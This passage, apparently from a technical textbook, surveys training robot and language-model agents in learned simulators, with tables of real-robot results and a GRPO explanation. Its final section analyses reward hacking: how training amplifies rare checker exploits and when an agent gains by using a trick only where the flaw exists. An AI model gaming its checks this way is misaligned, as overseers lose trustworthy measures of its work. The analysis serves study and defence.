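Robots are a better test of whether learned simulators are useful, because nobody has an exact simulator of everyday settings such as a kitchen sink. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot policy built on a language model by training it inside a video-prediction network. Each practice run needed only a starting picture and an instruction. The policy acted for up to 40 steps, and GPT-4o, a commercial vision-language model, judged from the predicted video whether the robot had succeeded. Engineers could create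 new tasks by adding objects to a picture or by having a model suggest new instructions.

The team then ran the policies on a real robot, 50 times per task. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for the starting policy, which was trained by imitation, and for policies trained further in a hand-built simulator and in the learned one.

| Task | Imitation only | Hand-built simulator | Learned simulator |
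|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The learned simulator's lead is more impressive because its training tasks did not include copies of these four tasks, while the hand-built simulator had them. However, the starting policy almost never completed most tasks in the hand-built simulator, so the team had to reward partial progress there. The two training runs therefore differed in their rewards as well as their simulators.

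Learned simulators make mistakes that build up over time. If a simulator makes a serious error on 1 per cent of steps, independently, a 40-step run has about a 67 per cent chance of containing no serious errors, and a 1,000-step run has almost no chance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes limiting this build-up by keeping predicted runs short and starting each one from a real recorded situation.

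A learned simulator can also produce convincing video that does not match the robot's commands. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two learned simulators, using the same starting policy and equal training budgets. Policies trained in the simulator that followed commands more faithfully improved on all four real-robot tasks, while those trained in the other showed no gain, or a decline, on two. The final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with the more faithful simulator on all four tasks. That is a difference of three to six successes in 25 trials per task, so each comparison is weak on its own.

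Other 2026 projects also report gains on real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that average success over four tasks rose from 43.4 per cent after imitation to 75.1 per cent after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot that added generated experience to its real practice averaged 82 per cent success over five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for a method without generated experience. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports a further gain of 13.3 per cent in real-world success from refining the simulator and the policy in turn.

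These results weaken the objection that most tasks lack a simulator. But someone has to collect the recordings, and the network predicts reliably only in situations similar to those it has learned from. With a learned simulator, the coverage premise is therefore a claim about the recorded data rather than the ranges that engineers chose.

### Agents built on language models

For an agent built on a language model, the environment can be anything that responds to its output, such as a website or a program that runs its code. Engineers vary the instructions, files and starting conditions, much as they vary friction in a robot simulator. The reward usually comes from a check at the end of the task, such as whether the code passes its tests.

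Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the advantage

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then makes the text of the better attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get an advantage of about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time would have at least one success in only about 3 per cent of groups of eight. Varied tasks therefore help only if some are easy enough for the model to start learning.

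Language models can also train by self-play. Two copies can play a text game, such as a negotiation with fixed payoffs, and a program determines the winner. Or one copy can write problems for the other to solve, and a program checks the answers. If the writer gets the most reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, that reward works like the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues, and the problems get harder as the solver improves. Both methods need an outside check because two copies that grade each other can settle on a shared mistake, just as the cars in Tartu settled on a private rule about who goes first.

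#### A reasoning model that learned to use robots

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far skills from simulated tasks transfer, starting with Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model that can also process images. At each turn the model receives camera pictures and the arm's position, writes out its reasoning and gives the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software then moves the joints. The reward is 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise, and the model learned without demonstrations.

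The model at first succeeded in only 1.6 per cent of episodes on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a one-armed robot. The team trained it with a variant of GRPO on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, leaving out LIBERO-Long, which has longer tasks. They added LIBERO-Long once the model had begun to succeed on it, then trained on two tasks from RoboDojo, a simulator with a two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in per cent.

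| Test | Before training | After LIBERO | After LIBERO and RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, before training on it | 0.4 | 39.0 | |
| RoboDojo, pick up an object | 10.7 | 39.9 | 71.2 (trained on it) |
| RoboDojo, align blocks | 13.0 | 17.0 | 78.8 (trained on it) |
| RoboLab-120, a third simulator | 5.4 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Real two-armed robot | 0 | 23 | 60 |

The results for LIBERO-Long and the RoboDojo pickup task show transfer to longer tasks and to a different robot in a different simulator. The gain on aligning blocks, from 13 to 17 per cent, could be due to chance, since the team ran at most 200 episodes per task. The real-robot tests used the same two kinds of task as RoboDojo, so their 60 per cent success rate shows transfer to a new robot and to the real world, but not to new tasks. That rate is based on 18 successes in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about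 42 to 75 per cent.

The reasoning model also followed new instructions better than π0.5, the robot policy that MolmoBot outperformed. When testers put π0.5 in a familiar LIBERO scene but asked for a different task, its success rate fell from 96.9 to 0.75 per cent, because it tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene. The reasoning model's rate fell from 74.4 to 57.4 per cent. However, π0.5 still did better when testers only reworded the instructions or changed the objects' appearance. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 results from other groups' tests.

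Much of this transfer probably depends on what the model could do before it controlled a robot. It could already read instructions and recognise objects, and the control software handled the motors, so the model did not have to learn each robot's physics in detail. The model also relied on careful prompts that describe the robot and its cameras. When the team told it to reason less before each move, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent. Collecting experience with this much reasoning takes a lot of compute, and the team stopped after two RoboDojo tasks mainly because it had too few GPUs.

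*RACaP* (2026) describes a different kind of agent, which controls a robot by writing code. Its developers built up its skills on 90 other LIBERO tasks. It then solved 46 per cent of LIBERO-Long episodes (23 of 50), while other code-writing methods solved 2 to 4 per cent. The two projects used different methods and tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. In both, though, practice on shorter or related tasks carried over to longer ones.

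### Reward hacking

All these methods rely on the reward measuring what the designers want. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Unlike in goal misgeneralisation, the reward itself is high for the wrong behaviour, so further training reinforces it.

XLand contains a mild example of reward hacking, although Stooke and colleagues do not call it that. In one handwritten task, the agent earned points while it was not holding a ball and the ball was not touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. One agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, scoring while it fell. A later agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is closer to what the designers intended. The Tartu cars that drove round a stop line to avoid the red-light penalty are another example.

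Training is good at finding such flaws because it reinforces any attempt that scores highly, however it got the score. In GRPO, if one attempt in eight passes by exploiting a flaw in the checker and the other seven fail, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, more than either success gets when two attempts succeed. A trick that first appears once in a thousand attempts can therefore become the model's usual behaviour, and more compute makes the model likelier to find the trick.

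Varying the environments helps less when more of them share the same flaw in the reward checker. Suppose an agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time when it attempts a task honestly, and a trick always passes the checker in a share f of the environments but earns no reward in the others. If the agent has to use one approach everywhere, the trick earns more reward whenever f is above 0.4. If every environment uses the same faulty checker, f is 1 and the trick always works, however much the engineers vary the objects, lighting or instructions. Randomisation can even make matters worse, because it trains a policy to rely on whatever stays the same between episodes, including the flaw.

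If the agent can tell which environments have the flaw, it can use the trick there and work honestly elsewhere, and it then earns

f + (1 − f) × 0.4.

This is more than 0.4 for any f above zero, so making the flaw rarer does not remove the incentive. The incentive shrinks as the agent's honest success rate rises, which suggests that reward hacking is most likely on tasks still too hard for the agent.

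A policy trained in a learned simulator can also learn actions that succeed only because the simulator's predictions are wrong. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes methods that guard against this by keeping each policy update conservative. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from human play has a similar effect. Such penalties change the training objective, so they count against the claim that better environments are enough.

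The engineers can instead correct the checker, or test the agent with a different measure from the one it trained on. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged the predicted videos during training, but the final scores came from a real robot, so fooling GPT-4o cannot fully explain the higher success rates on three of the four tasks. This safeguard works for opening a drawer, because anyone can see whether the drawer is open. It is much harder to apply to an agent that gives advice or writes long reports, because no program can check the results reliably and a person may also be fooled.
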